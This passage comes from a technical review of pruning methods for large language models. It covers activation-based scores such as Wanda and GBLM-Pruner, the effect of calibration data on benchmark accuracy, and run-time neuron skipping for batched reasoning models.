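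Even taken at face value, these results give only limited support for using activation size to decide how much to prune each layer. The percentile method lowered LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity only from 10.48 to 10.45 and didn't improve Mistral-7B at all. On LLaMA-2-7B, using the mean activation instead of the 99th percentile gave a perplexity of 13.78, worse than pruning every layer equally. When the percentile scores set the pruning levels without limits, some layers lost 88 per cent of their weights and perplexity rose to 67.21.

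The three studies are compatible because two found gradients useful for choosing what to remove during fine-tuning, while the third found them harmful for deciding how much to cut from each layer of a finished model.

**Combining the two.** There is also some evidence for using gradients to choose weights in a finished model. Kara laouar and colleagues report that GBLM-Pruner, which adds a gradient term to Wanda's score, consistently beat both Wanda and SparseGPT on LLaMA-2-7B at 50 per cent sparsity. They extend the idea to whole channels with the score

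$$\sqrt{\big(\overline{|W|}\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2\big)\,\big(\overline{|W|\,G}\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2\big)},$$

where G is the average absolute gradient of each weight and the bars denote averages over the weights that read channel j. With 20 per cent of the model removed and LoRA training afterwards, perplexity was 6.80, compared with 5.47 for the unpruned model.

Unlike Wanda's score, this one changes when we rescale a channel without changing the function the model computes. Suppose we multiply a channel by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The first bracket stays the same. In the second, each weight's gradient grows a hundredfold, which cancels the smaller weight, but the activation norm also grows a hundredfold. The score therefore rises by a factor of 10. The gradient of a weight already contains the activation, so the second bracket counts it twice.

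### Dependence on calibration data

All activation scores depend on the calibration data, the sample text used to measure them. A common choice is 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. If a channel is active only on computer code and the sample contains no code, the channel's norm is zero, and Wanda removes every weight that multiplies it.

Tian and colleagues tested whether adding examples of the intended tasks helps. They pruned half the weights of Qwen-3 32B, first with 128 passages from C4 and then with another 128 examples from the training sets of three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), MedQA (medical licensing questions) and ARC (school science questions).

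| Calibration data | Perplexity | MMLU | MedQA | ARC | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 6.45 | 80.77% | 74.55% | 62.07% | 72.46% |
| C4 | 8.38 | 76.93% | 69.05% | 56.06% | 67.34% |
| C4 and task examples | 8.45 | 76.58% | 70.15% | 58.36% | 68.36% |

The task examples recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, although MMLU and perplexity got slightly worse. The gain was 1.4 points with 75 per cent of the weights removed. With 90 per cent removed, both versions scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

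We can't attribute the whole gain to the choice of text, because the second version also used twice as many examples and a different score. If a channel had similar norms on both kinds of text, its weights received the sum of their two scores. Otherwise, they received only the score from the text on which the channel was more active. This roughly doubles the scores of channels that are similarly active on both kinds of text, so it would change the ranking even if the task examples contained nothing new.

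How well pruning appears to work also depends on the measure used. In another test, Tian and colleagues made Wanda remove exactly four of every eight neighbouring weights, a pattern that some hardware can exploit. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 8.38 to 7.67, but mean accuracy on the three benchmarks fell from 67.34 to 64.28 per cent, possibly because some weights that hardly affect the prediction of Wikipedia articles are important for answering exam questions.

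Jamshidi and Shvets mention an earlier finding that Wanda gives stable results with different calibration samples. This suggests that the random choice of samples matters little, but the samples were all web text, and other kinds of text might give different results. Kara laouar and colleagues took their calibration samples from WikiText-2, the same collection of Wikipedia articles on which they measured perplexity. All the methods they compared had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the perplexities may be lower than they would be with other calibration text.

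### Skipping units at run time

Another approach is to keep every neuron but skip the least active ones while the model runs. Skipping a neuron while its activation is small usually does little harm, unless its outgoing weights are large. Neurons that rarely fire remain available when they are needed, whereas pruning by average activation might remove them.

In *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) tested pruning methods on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Methods that chose what to prune before generation began did badly, whether they based the choice on calibration text, as Wanda does, or on the user's prompt. The researchers explain that the set of active neurons changes over thousands of generated tokens.

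TEAL, which keeps choosing which neurons to skip as the model runs, did well when the model processed one text at a time. In tests on four models with a target of skipping half the neurons, its average accuracy was 58.4 to 67.7 points below the full model's when several texts were processed together, as is usual in commercial services.

A fixed threshold causes problems when a model processes texts in batches. For speed, all the texts in a batch have to share one list of neurons to skip, so the method first combines their activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on four texts are 3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the threshold is 1. If the model processed each text separately, it would use the neuron for the first and skip it for the others. The mean is 0.9, so a shared list based on the mean skips the neuron for all four, even though its activation on the first is well above the threshold. TEAL's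 threshold was set beforehand on single texts. Combined activations have a different distribution, so the share of neurons TEAL skips drifts away from the target.

Kim and colleagues instead rank the neurons and keep a fixed number, which depends only on the order of the activations. They first divide each token's activations by the L2 norm of that token's whole activation vector, so that tokens with large activations don't dominate. For a text of T tokens, neuron i's score is

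$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{z_{t,i}^2}{\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2}}.$$

For a batch of texts, the pruning method uses each neuron's highest score on any of them. About every 20 tokens, it briefly runs the full model to measure the activations again, then updates the list of neurons to keep. It also records each neuron's highest score so far, which helps to keep neurons that fall silent for a while and then fire again.

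With batches of four texts, the method's average accuracy on one 7-billion-parameter model was 39.7 points higher than TEAL's. Using the mean instead of the highest score changed average accuracy by only 1.2 points, but replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold brought back much of the accuracy loss. The new method still fell roughly 19 to 28 points short of the full model, if TEAL's losses were measured at the same batch size. It ran 1.4 times as fast when it skipped half the neurons.
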